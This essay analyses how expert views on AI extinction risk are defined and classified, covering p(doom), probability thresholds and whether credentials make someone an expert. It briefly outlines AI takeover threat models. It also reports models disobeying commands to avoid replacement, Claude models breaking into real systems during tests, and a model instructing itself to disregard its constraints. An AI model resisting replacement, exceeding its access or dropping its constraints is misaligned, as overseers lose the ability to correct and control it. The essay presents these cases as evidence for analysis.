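# Defining and classifying expert views on AI extinction risk

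## What experts are asked to estimate: extinction, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

Experts disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, the death of all humans. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, but wide public argument began only in 2023, when several of the field's most honoured researchers started to warn of the danger. Reporters, pollsters and the experts themselves have since sorted experts into camps, usually by the probability they give to disaster and sometimes by their qualifications, such as a professorship, a prize or a job at a company that builds AI models. Sorting by probability works only if everyone is estimating the same event, and experts are often estimating different ones.

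The worry mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Developers train a modern model and watch how it behaves rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources, which would give a very capable one a reason to resist its operators. If it also planned and hacked better than they did, they might be unable to stop it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) gives an early example in which no one intends harm. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Disaster could also come from human misuse, such as a terrorist designing a virus with AI help, or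 from a slow erosion of human control.

Sceptics dispute different steps in this argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. Tests at the AI company Anthropic in 2025 are some evidence against this, because in some scenarios models disobeyed direct commands in order to prevent their own replacement. Other researchers have called the scenario science fiction because they did not expect human-level AI soon, an objection that weakens as AI systems improve. Others accept that each step is possible but doubt that all of them will happen. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, objects to a calculation that supports this view by splitting the argument into five steps and multiplying their probabilities. Even if each step has a 90% probability, the product is only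 59%. The multiplication is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people who forget this will get a figure that is too low.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and permanent disempowerment

Extinction is the easiest of these outcomes to define. Existential catastrophe is a wider category, and the term goes back to a paper by Bostrom, who sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal) and called only those that are both global and terminal "existential". The definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In Bostrom's view, a Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for a decade would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use permanence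 as the criterion. They class a disaster that strikes about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic, and as existential only if humanity can never regain its full potential.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, of which only the "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity never develops much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only an extremely narrow range of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation gradually changes until the things people value have almost entirely disappeared. The last two classes depend on what one finds desirable, so people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a particular future meets it.

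Permanent disempowerment is the AI outcome that is hardest to classify. Humans survive but lose control of their future to AI systems for good. This could range from an AI keeping a thousand people on a space station forever to people living in growing comfort on Earth while AI systems take the rest of the reachable universe. Many people would not call the comfortable version a catastrophe, but it plausibly fits Bostrom's wording, because humanity has lost nearly everything it might have become. However, Bostrom wrote of Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes AI, so one could argue that little potential would be lost if the AI systems did something worthwhile with the galaxies. Later writers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, refer to humanity's potential, which makes that argument harder to sustain.

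The word "doom" is looser and blurs these distinctions. *Disambiguating Doom*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, separated five things that people meant by it. Three are relevant here: the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of much of the future's value. (The other two concern the total number of observers who will ever live and whether life from Earth ever spreads to the stars.) These three outcomes don't always occur together. Billions could die and humanity recover. An eternal dystopia would destroy the future's value but leave people alive. Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe if a worthier species took their place.

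### How p(doom) came into use

The expression p(doom) borrows the notation of probability theory, in which p(x) is the probability of x. It now means a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though the exact outcome and time span vary between speakers. Its earliest known use is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler was mocking the idea, asking why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggesting that predicting the end of the world was a good way to get attention. He was not writing specifically about AI, and his examples included the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the chance of a global disaster at one half, and the climate campaigner Al Gore. A year later Tyler used the expression again to criticise an organisation that raised money to reduce the danger from AI.

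Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of estimating p(doom), describes the term as an inside joke among rationalists, the community around LessWrong. By late 2021, AI safety researchers were using it seriously in written debates with one another. It reached the public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, began to speak about the risks. Within months, newspapers were explaining the term to their readers, and interviewers were asking executives for their estimates.

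A p(doom) figure is a degree of belief. The Cosmos Institute contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to show that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. No records exist for the end of humanity, and Grey and Segerie note that there is also no standard method for arriving at a p(doom). Such figures may still be useful. Bostrom pointed to the first atomic test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People later learned that this was physically impossible, but the decision had to be based on what was known at the time, and on that basis the risk was real. A degree of belief does, however, require a clear statement of what the belief is about.

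### Four facts behind a quoted number

To interpret a p(doom) figure in a headline, a reader needs to know which outcome the speaker meant, what time span the figure covers, whether it assumes that someone builds very advanced AI, and whether it was a considered estimate or an offhand remark.

The outcome being estimated matters because an expert may give existential catastrophe a much higher probability than extinction. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has put the probability of extinction at about 20% and the probability that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future at about 50%. Grey and Segerie conflate the two outcomes when they report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean extinction risk of 14.4%, since the question also covered permanent disempowerment of similar severity.

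King (2024) found in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that some people use "p(doom)" to mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five or ten years, while others mean within 80 to 200 years. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently meant at any point in the future. Someone who thinks today's language models are a dead end, but that whatever replaces them will be hard to control, can consistently give a very low figure for extinction by 2030 and a high one for extinction by 2100.

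The conditions attached to an estimate are easier to miss. King's list also includes the chance that everyone dies *if* somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), and the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence. Bengio's widely quoted 20% from 2023 factored in a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, so it would have been higher if he had assumed that such AI would arrive. People also make different assumptions about how the world will respond. Some give a low number because they expect humanity to become frightened and slow down, and it would be a mistake to group them with people who think the technology is harmless.

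The figures also differ in how much thought went into them, and what kind. Hinton has given two considered answers: more than 50% as a personal impression, and 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Other entries in the published lists were never estimates of doom. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expressed little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% in a scenario where very powerful AI arrives soon. One public list records this as a p(doom) of 10–90%, and Grey and Segerie put Karnofsky down for 50%.

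The same beliefs can produce very different numbers depending on the outcome and condition chosen. Suppose a researcher gives a 4% probability to extinction from AI and a further 12% to permanent disempowerment. Either outcome could happen only if someone builds superintelligence, which the researcher thinks is 50% likely. The unconditional probabilities are then 4% for extinction and 4 + 12 = 16% for either outcome. Dividing by the probability of superintelligence gives the conditional probabilities, which are 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8% for extinction and 16 ÷ 0.5 = 32% for either outcome.

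| | Extinction only | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability | 4% | 16% |
| Probability if someone builds superintelligence | 8% | 32% |

The researcher could truthfully give any of these four answers to the question "What is your p(doom)?" Adding a time limit would create more possible answers. For example, if half of the 4% chance of extinction falls after 2100, the chance of extinction by 2100 is 2%. If a journalist classifies anyone who answers 10% or more as worried, only the answers in the right-hand column would put the researcher in that group. If the threshold is 5%, all of the four answers except 4% would do so.

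### Whether disempowerment counts as doom

People who follow the subject closely may not agree on what "doom" covers. In a small poll on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long taken an interest in existential risk, respondents were shown a scale of futures, from mass suffering to a world where everyone grows richer but inequality widens, and asked to pick the mildest they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. Twelve people also estimated the probability of mass loss of life if AGI arrives. Their median was 15%, as was the median for disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median respondent's p(doom) was therefore about 15%, but could have been closer to 30% under Bostrom's definition. Twenty-one volunteers from one website are weak evidence about experts in general, but they were unusually likely to know the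 formal definition, and most of them used the word differently.

Speakers can use this ambiguity to mislead listeners, or do so by accident. One LessWrong contributor has argued that a low p(doom) often stands in for a much bolder claim. A person who says 20%, meaning extinction or something close to it, may give listeners the impression that the other 80% is fine, even though the speaker expects AI to take nearly all of humanity's future in most of those cases. A p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% or even 98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Conversely, someone can announce a very high p(doom) that includes mild disempowerment and let the audience think they are predicting that everybody dies. A commenter on King's post imagined two people who both think disempowerment very likely and killing unlikely. One reports a p(doom) of 90% and the other 5%, so they think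 they disagree about what AI will do, when they actually disagree about whether disempowerment is worth accepting.

People may also conflate extinction with existential catastrophe in good faith. To most English speakers an "existential" threat is a threat to one's existence, and few people outside philosophy worry that humanity might never settle other galaxies. Some also think the distinction makes little practical difference, because an AI that seized control would be very unlikely to leave humans in peace, so they give the two outcomes nearly the same probability. If someone finds such an AI plausible, perhaps because sparing humanity would use so few of its resources, their two probabilities will be far apart, and a single figure will leave out most of what they believe.

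King advises dropping p(doom) and naming the event instead. Defenders of p(doom) reply that a crude number is still better than a vague statement of concern, because it separates people who think disaster is a serious possibility from people who put it at one in a thousand. They have a point about the extremes. In the made-up case above, the choice of outcome and condition changed the answer by a factor of eight, which is too little to turn 0.1% into 90% but easily enough to move someone across a threshold of 5% or 10%.

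## Broad definitions: anyone who gives extinction a non-negligible probability

The simplest way to sort experts by probability is to choose a threshold and count everyone whose estimate reaches it as worried. A low threshold makes this a broad definition. The people it includes are usually called "doomers", but only one of that word's several meanings matches the broad definition.

### From peak oil to AI

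"Doomer" is older than the public argument about AI. By 2008, people on internet forums about peak oil (the point at which world oil production begins to fall for good) were using the word for those who expected society to collapse afterwards. Some were resigned to the collapse and others were preparing for it. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, advised visitors to his website to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and think about not having children. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The word spread further in 2019, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe.

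This history makes the word suggest surrender, which fits few of the people who worry about AI. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer. In the *plausible* sense, a doomer thinks AI-caused extinction is likely enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. In the *probable* sense, a doomer thinks extinction will most likely happen but is still worth trying to prevent. AISafety.info gives as examples Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. In the *inevitable* sense, a doomer thinks nothing can be done, so there is no point in trying. This attitude is familiar in arguments about the climate but rare in arguments about AI.

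Even Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is not a doomer if the word means someone who believes extinction is inevitable. He puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% and has not paid into a retirement account for a decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. In the same interview, he said "I don't think it's inevitable" and described working to prevent it.

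The plausible sense of "doomer" matches the broad definition. It covers far more people than the other two senses, since AISafety.info attributes it to many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts and to the heads of AI companies. But not everyone who says "doomer" means it this way. In *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a forum post against the label, the writer had taken it to mean someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but found that a few people at a party understood it differently. Explanations also differ for Liron Shapira, a podcast host on the subject who calls himself "a longtime AI doomer" in Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*. The interviewer there explains the word as meaning that Shapira worries superintelligence *could* threaten humanity. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a blogger who took part in a live debate with him explains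 it as a belief that AI has a roughly 50% chance of killing everyone within our lifetimes.

### The threshold rule

A numerical threshold, t, removes some of this vagueness. A person belongs to the category if the probability they give to human extinction from AI is at least t. Lowering t can add people to the category but never remove them. A broad definition sets t low, though its supporters seldom say what probability counts as "non-negligible".

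The rule works only if p means the same thing in every estimate, which is rarely true of public ones. Some estimates of different things can still be compared. The probability of extinction within ten years cannot be higher than the probability of extinction by 2100, which cannot be higher than the probability of any existential catastrophe by 2100. Someone who gives 12% to extinction within ten years is therefore above a 10% threshold on all three questions. The inference doesn't work in reverse, because someone who gives 12% to existential catastrophe might give extinction 11% or 0.5%.

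The table applies the rule to nine people who have spoken publicly about the risk. The last column gives the highest threshold (1%, 5%, 10% or 50%) that each person's statements about extinction risk clearly meet.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Date | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction | Within a decade | September 2026 | 10% |
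| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | September 2026 | 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | Not stated | September 2026 | 10% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | One in three | Extinction | Within 10 years | October 2026 | 10% |
| Liron Shapira, podcaster | About 50% | Extinction | Within our lifetimes | 2026 | 50%, narrowly |
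| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% | Extinction | Under 10 years | October 2026 | 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated | Quoted September 2026 | 50%, if doom means extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 2025 | Unknown |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Not stated | Quoted September 2026 | Unknown |

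Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% or 10% removes nobody from this list, but raising it to 50% removes Hinton, Nanda and Turner. Turner told a conference in Delhi that the chance was one in three but "depends on what we do next", according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. It is unclear whether Hubinger stays, because the estimate that the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives only a minimum. Nanda's "at least 10%", which appears in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, also gives only a minimum. But in a fuller version of his answer, which Live Hindustan reported in Hindi, Nanda adds that extinction is more likely not to happen, which places him below 50%.

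The choice between 1% and 10% matters more for people who are less often in the news. The blogger who debated with Shapira published a p(doom) of 3.38% and raised it to 17.42% a year later. This writer was a doomer all along under a 1% threshold, but became one only during that year under a threshold of 5% or 10%. A list of doomers therefore needs a date as well as a threshold, because people's estimates change. Some have changed more than the blogger's. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, according to the quotations collected in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

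A threshold of 10% is hard to apply because so many people choose exactly that number. Asked on the BBC programme *Newsnight* whether the chance of AI killing everyone was greater than 10%, Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one, as reported in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. A rule of p ≥ 10% would include him, while p > 10% would exclude him. Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, and it makes little sense to let the choice between ≥ and > decide how to classify someone who uses it that way. With a 50% threshold, Hinton's classification would depend on which of his figures is used, since his personal impression has been above 50%.

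How to classify Amodei depends on what "really, really badly" means. The phrase comes from an Axios event in 2025, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also attributes to him an estimate of a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". Neither is a probability of extinction, though the distinction is easily lost. NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* reports that in November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the heads of the main AI companies were estimating a 10% to 50% chance of extinction if they succeed. That may be true of some of them, but it goes beyond Amodei's published words. Classifying LeCun requires knowing how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. If he put that at 10%, something "a lot less likely" might still be above 1%.

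For some people, the choice of outcome matters as much as the threshold. An anonymous professor on the alignment team of a major AI company gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 25% and permanent disempowerment 85%, according to AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. These outcomes must overlap, since their probabilities add up to more than 100%. With a threshold of 50%, this researcher counts as a doomer if the outcome is permanent disempowerment, but not if it is extinction.

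### The argument for a low threshold

Supporters of a broad definition can argue that even a small chance of extinction deserves priority because the loss would be so great. On this view, anyone who gives extinction a small but real chance is committed to treating it as a priority, whether or not they feel like a doomer. If both claims are right, a low threshold marks the important division, between people who give extinction a probability of at least a few per cent and people who dismiss it, and the difference between 5% and 50% matters little.

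With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 83 million lives, not counting anyone not yet born. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) make a more careful version of this argument. They model a benevolent planner deciding for all humanity whether to accept some risk of an AI takeover in return for much faster economic growth. The planner will pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and may prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk cannot be reduced to zero. This is because each further gain in wealth adds less to wellbeing than the last, so no amount of growth makes up for extinction.

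The result depends on whether wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer. If it can, a sufficiently rich future can outweigh the chance of an early end, and the planner may take the gamble. Growiec and Prettner regard this case as unrealistic, and find that even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount to make the gamble safer. Their model shows what someone with a given p and ordinary risk aversion ought to want, but not whether p is 10% or one in a million.

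The trouble with the argument is that it doesn't lead to any particular threshold. Suppose a safety measure costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk, and that extinction would be a loss of L, in the same units as the cost. The measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (r × L).

If each of 8.3 billion lives is valued at $10 million, L is $83 quadrillion. A measure that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk is then worth its cost whenever p is above about 0.012%. That threshold is far below 1% and would include many people who call themselves sceptics. A measure that sacrifices much more, such as giving up the medical benefits of advanced AI for decades, would need a much higher p. "Non-negligible" therefore depends on the proposed response to the risk, and no single value of t suits every proposal.

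Another way to set the threshold is to compare AI with other risks. In an interview with Pethokoukis, *Is humanity prepared to handle catastrophic threats?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, supernovae and other natural dangers, so the natural risk must be below roughly one in 2,000 per century, or 0.05%. A 1% chance of extinction from AI this century would be at least twenty times the natural risk. This is a reasonable ground for calling 1% non-negligible, though it supports calling 0.5% non-negligible almost as well.

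Some people reject this reasoning when the probability is very small. Anyone can imagine a one-in-a-million route to catastrophe for almost any activity, so a rule that gave priority to all of them would not set any priorities. This objection is strong against a threshold of 0.01% but weak against one of 10%, because people refuse 10% risks of death all the time. In an interview described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton said that nobody would get into a car if they were told it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

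### Equal numbers, different policies

The claim that anyone who gives extinction a non-negligible probability must treat it as a priority is harder to defend, because people with similar estimates act very differently. Hubinger and Nanda both give extinction at least a 10% probability, and both work for companies building the technology. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger in September 2026, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct but stayed at the company.

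They also disagree about what governments should do. Soares wants to halt the training of general-purpose AI but keep narrow systems, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Yoshua Bengio wants limits on deploying models that could evade human control, that Coxon has suggested agreements between companies to pace their work and perhaps a temporary ban on raising capabilities, and that Hinton mainly urges caution. Soares's higher probability estimate could explain his position, but such estimates don't explain the differences among people who are all near 10%.

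OpenAI and Anthropic both say they expect to be able to manage the risks, according to *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer carried by the Hindustan Times. Many people in the industry also think superintelligence is coming whatever they do, and that the only open questions are who will control it and for what purpose. Someone who believes this and takes extinction very seriously might join a careful company to keep a careless one from building it first. Critics see this as a rationalisation, and companies do have a commercial incentive to build superintelligence. But the reasoning is coherent, and it allows someone to make preventing extinction a high priority while working on technology that others want to ban.

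The commitment therefore holds only in a weak form. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability should be able to explain a lack of interest in reducing it, but can consistently support or oppose a particular law. AISafety.info makes a related complaint that the word "doomer" combines how likely a person thinks extinction is with what the person wants to do about AI. The writer Rob Bensinger has proposed replacing the word with one set of terms for the probability and another for views on whether and when to build AGI.

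Some people treat the risk as a priority but give no probability for it. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, refuses to give a figure because it would be "just guessing". She says only that the risk is "not zero", which is compatible with one in a billion. Yet she thinks it deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, and calls it irresponsible to stop talking about it. She is a doomer in the plausible sense, but the threshold rule cannot classify her without a probability.

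Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, he called catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers never intended, "plausible but unlikely". A threshold of 1% might well make Shah a doomer, since "unlikely" could easily mean 5%. His job is to reduce the risk, so he has the commitment that the low threshold is meant to identify. But he plainly disagrees with the doomers he would be grouped with, and Wiblin asks him in the same interview where he thinks they go wrong.

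### One category from 5% to 99%

Shah's case points to how much disagreement a broad definition contains. Odds are a natural scale for measuring it because new evidence multiplies them. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which are about 1,900 times higher. A sceptic who gives extinction a probability of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, about 53 times lower than those of someone at 5%. It would therefore take much stronger evidence to bring the person at 5% up to 99% than to bring the sceptic up to 5%. Yet a threshold of 5% groups the people at 5% and 99% together and leaves out the sceptic.

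People in this group know how far apart their estimates are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said in 2023 that doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". That criticism applies to Hinton's usual range and, at the time, would have applied to most of the people who fit a broad definition.

Bensinger's terms divide the group into probability bands. People below 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", those at about 2–20% are "AGI-wary", those at about 20–80% are "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% are "AGI-grim". Hinton is wary, Turner and Shapira are alarmed, and Yampolskiy is grim. Hubinger and Soares have given only lower limits, so each could belong to more than one band. The bands describe people better than a single threshold does, but they can still separate people with similar estimates, and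 none of the names is widely used.

Whether the breadth is a fault depends on the decision the category is used for. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Passengers who believe the chance is 10% and those who believe it is 99% would all refuse to fly, but they would disagree about what to do next. The first group might pay for more testing and hope to fly later, while the second would scrap the aircraft. A broad definition therefore suits questions such as whether governments should fund research on the problem, but it is poorly suited to deciding between regulating the technology and banning it.

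### Whether the numbers are forecasts

Several critics dispute the assumption behind these definitions that a person's p measures something. Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND, says that extinction estimates pass for quantitative forecasts by qualified people but are "better understood as prophecies". He thinks each one rests on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. His remarks appear in a sceptical Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects on methodological grounds in an article carried by Scripps News. She says that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove, and that otherwise it resembles a religious argument.

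The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most systematic version of this argument in 2024. A probability can come from the record of similar past events, as Graunt's did for child deaths in London, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid strike does. Estimates of human extinction from AI have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster has good judgement about events that happen at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

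Hinton agrees with much of this. He has told CNN that anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research, Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, not to make a prediction. If so, his 10% is closer to a warning than a measurement. It supports counting him as a doomer in the plausible sense, but it gives no reason to rank him above someone who says 8%.

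An example makes Khlaaf's point about testing more precise. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it none. If humanity survives the ten years, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 100%, so the result favours the second by only about 1.1 to 1. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to compare them. If humanity survives, a forecaster who had said 50% would lose to the second by 2 to 1, and one who had said 99.99% would lose by 10,000 to 1. Very high estimates over a short period can therefore be tested quite well, but almost no result would rule out the low estimates on which a broad definition depends.

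The same calculation counts against confident sceptics. Ten more years of survival will do little to show that the risk was 0% rather than 10%. On *Newsnight* Hinton called it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%, arguing that nobody has faced anything like this before. If 10% is unreliable because there is no record or theory to base it on, "negligible" is unreliable for the same reason. A critic can avoid this problem by making no estimate, but the Los Angeles Times column makes one when it declares that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind.

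Some critics go beyond method and argue that the estimates are too high. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome large obstacles. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus with building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. Soares replies that such details are irrelevant because the danger comes from an AI able to start from almost nothing and develop methods that people haven't thought of, an argument Xing calls handwaving.

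The RAND study assesses three known routes to extinction, so an upper limit on the risk from those routes does not cover others. A response, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, calls the study's conclusion overconfident for a similar reason, because it leaves out much of why leading researchers are worried. But appealing to methods that nobody can describe does not help determine whether the probability of extinction is 5% or 50%. The response concedes that calculation can do little to prove or disprove such scenarios and that much depends on what a person finds plausible.

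Ord defends the use of numbers more modestly. He put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century, from all causes, at about one in six. He says that if he had written only that the risk was "grave", readers would not have known whether he meant that or something like one in 1,000. This is a good reason to state a number, but not to read much into its exact value. Separating people who say one in six from people who say one in 1,000 is consistent with how Ord intended the numbers to be used, but separating 9% from 11% is not.

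Even without a number, a government must still decide whether to let companies train more powerful models, and either choice makes sense only on some view of the risk. In terms of the earlier formula, a government that rejects a safety measure is acting as though p were below c ÷ (r × L). It has taken a position on whether the risk justifies the measure's cost, but an observer can't infer p from the decision, because the government may simply think that the measure costs too much or wouldn't work.

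Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. People with very different estimates could support such policies, which include better computer security and closer monitoring of biological laboratories. A halt to training general-purpose AI, however, is justified only if the risk is substantial, so someone who declines to estimate the risk and supports only policies that would help regardless is in effect opposing a halt.

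## Narrow definitions: only credentialed insiders count

If estimates of extinction risk rest on personal judgement, it makes sense to ask whose judgement to trust. A narrow definition of expertise excludes anyone without the right credentials, whatever their estimate. Few people state this as a formal rule, and it usually appears when a commentator gives a warning extra weight because of where the speaker worked. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, does this for Jacob Coxon by telling readers that Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, where AI systems "actually get built".

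The strictest definition counts only insiders, meaning current and former technical employees of companies building the most advanced AI models. Looser definitions also accept academic credentials, and who qualifies depends largely on which credentials are accepted.

### Credentials that come apart

A person could qualify as an expert through a job at a leading AI company, publications, a major prize, seniority, work on AI safety, or knowledge of another relevant field such as biology, war or risk analysis. Few people have more than two or three of these qualifications, and people who share one often disagree about extinction.

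Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, but LeCun is not worried about it (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A high citation count doesn't establish that someone is an expert on the risk either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, has more than 65,000 citations and signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, yet he called extinction "very unlikely" in an interview with Shapira (*AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*). Vardi is known largely for using logic to prove that computer systems work correctly, which is a different skill from training language models.

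Seniority can mean years in the field or rank in a company. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), is senior in the first sense. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for only about three years, but on the newest models. Whether a rule favours Kaplan, who thinks the doomers are wrong, or Coxon depends on whether it rewards long experience or recent access.

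| Person | Job at a leading AI company | Turing Award | Works on AI safety | View of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | Yes | No | Worried |
| Yoshua Bengio | No | Yes | Yes | Worried |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly Meta | Yes | No | "Zero concerns" |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | No | Yes | Worried |
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | No | No | Worried |
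| Heidy Khlaaf | Formerly OpenAI | No | Yes | Critical of the estimates |
| Roman Yampolskiy | No | No | Yes | Worried |
| Moshe Vardi | No | No | No | "Very unlikely" |
| Eric Xing | No | No | No | Sceptical |

Each of the three credentials in the table belongs to at least one worried person and at least one who is unworried or critical. Xing has none of the three, but is the only person listed with a doctorate in microbiology, which matters if the danger is an engineered virus.

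Nobody in the table is mainly a risk analyst. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) names large gaps in risk analysis as one reason the danger from AI is so uncertain. Experience managing risk in a company may not fill those gaps. The paper notes that ISO 31000, a widely used standard, mostly concerns risks to an organisation, whereas advanced AI also puts the rest of society at risk.

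### The argument for insiders

The case for listening to insiders rests on three premises: the best evidence about advanced models is private, insiders see it, and they have something to lose by speaking out, so they probably mean what they say. If all three are true, an insider's warning deserves more weight than an outsider's opinion. Ignoring outsiders altogether would be justified only if they also had nothing to add.

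Recent events support the first premise. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In September OpenAI published new cases of misbehaviour, including an unreleased model that wrote itself an instruction to "disregard its normal constraints", as Scripps News reported. Outsiders could not study these cases until the companies chose to describe them.

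Anthropic's interpretation changed, however, even though it had the records. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the company first described the break-ins as operational failures more than alignment failures. About two months later, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. By then outsiders could join the argument, and Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, which better security practices might address.

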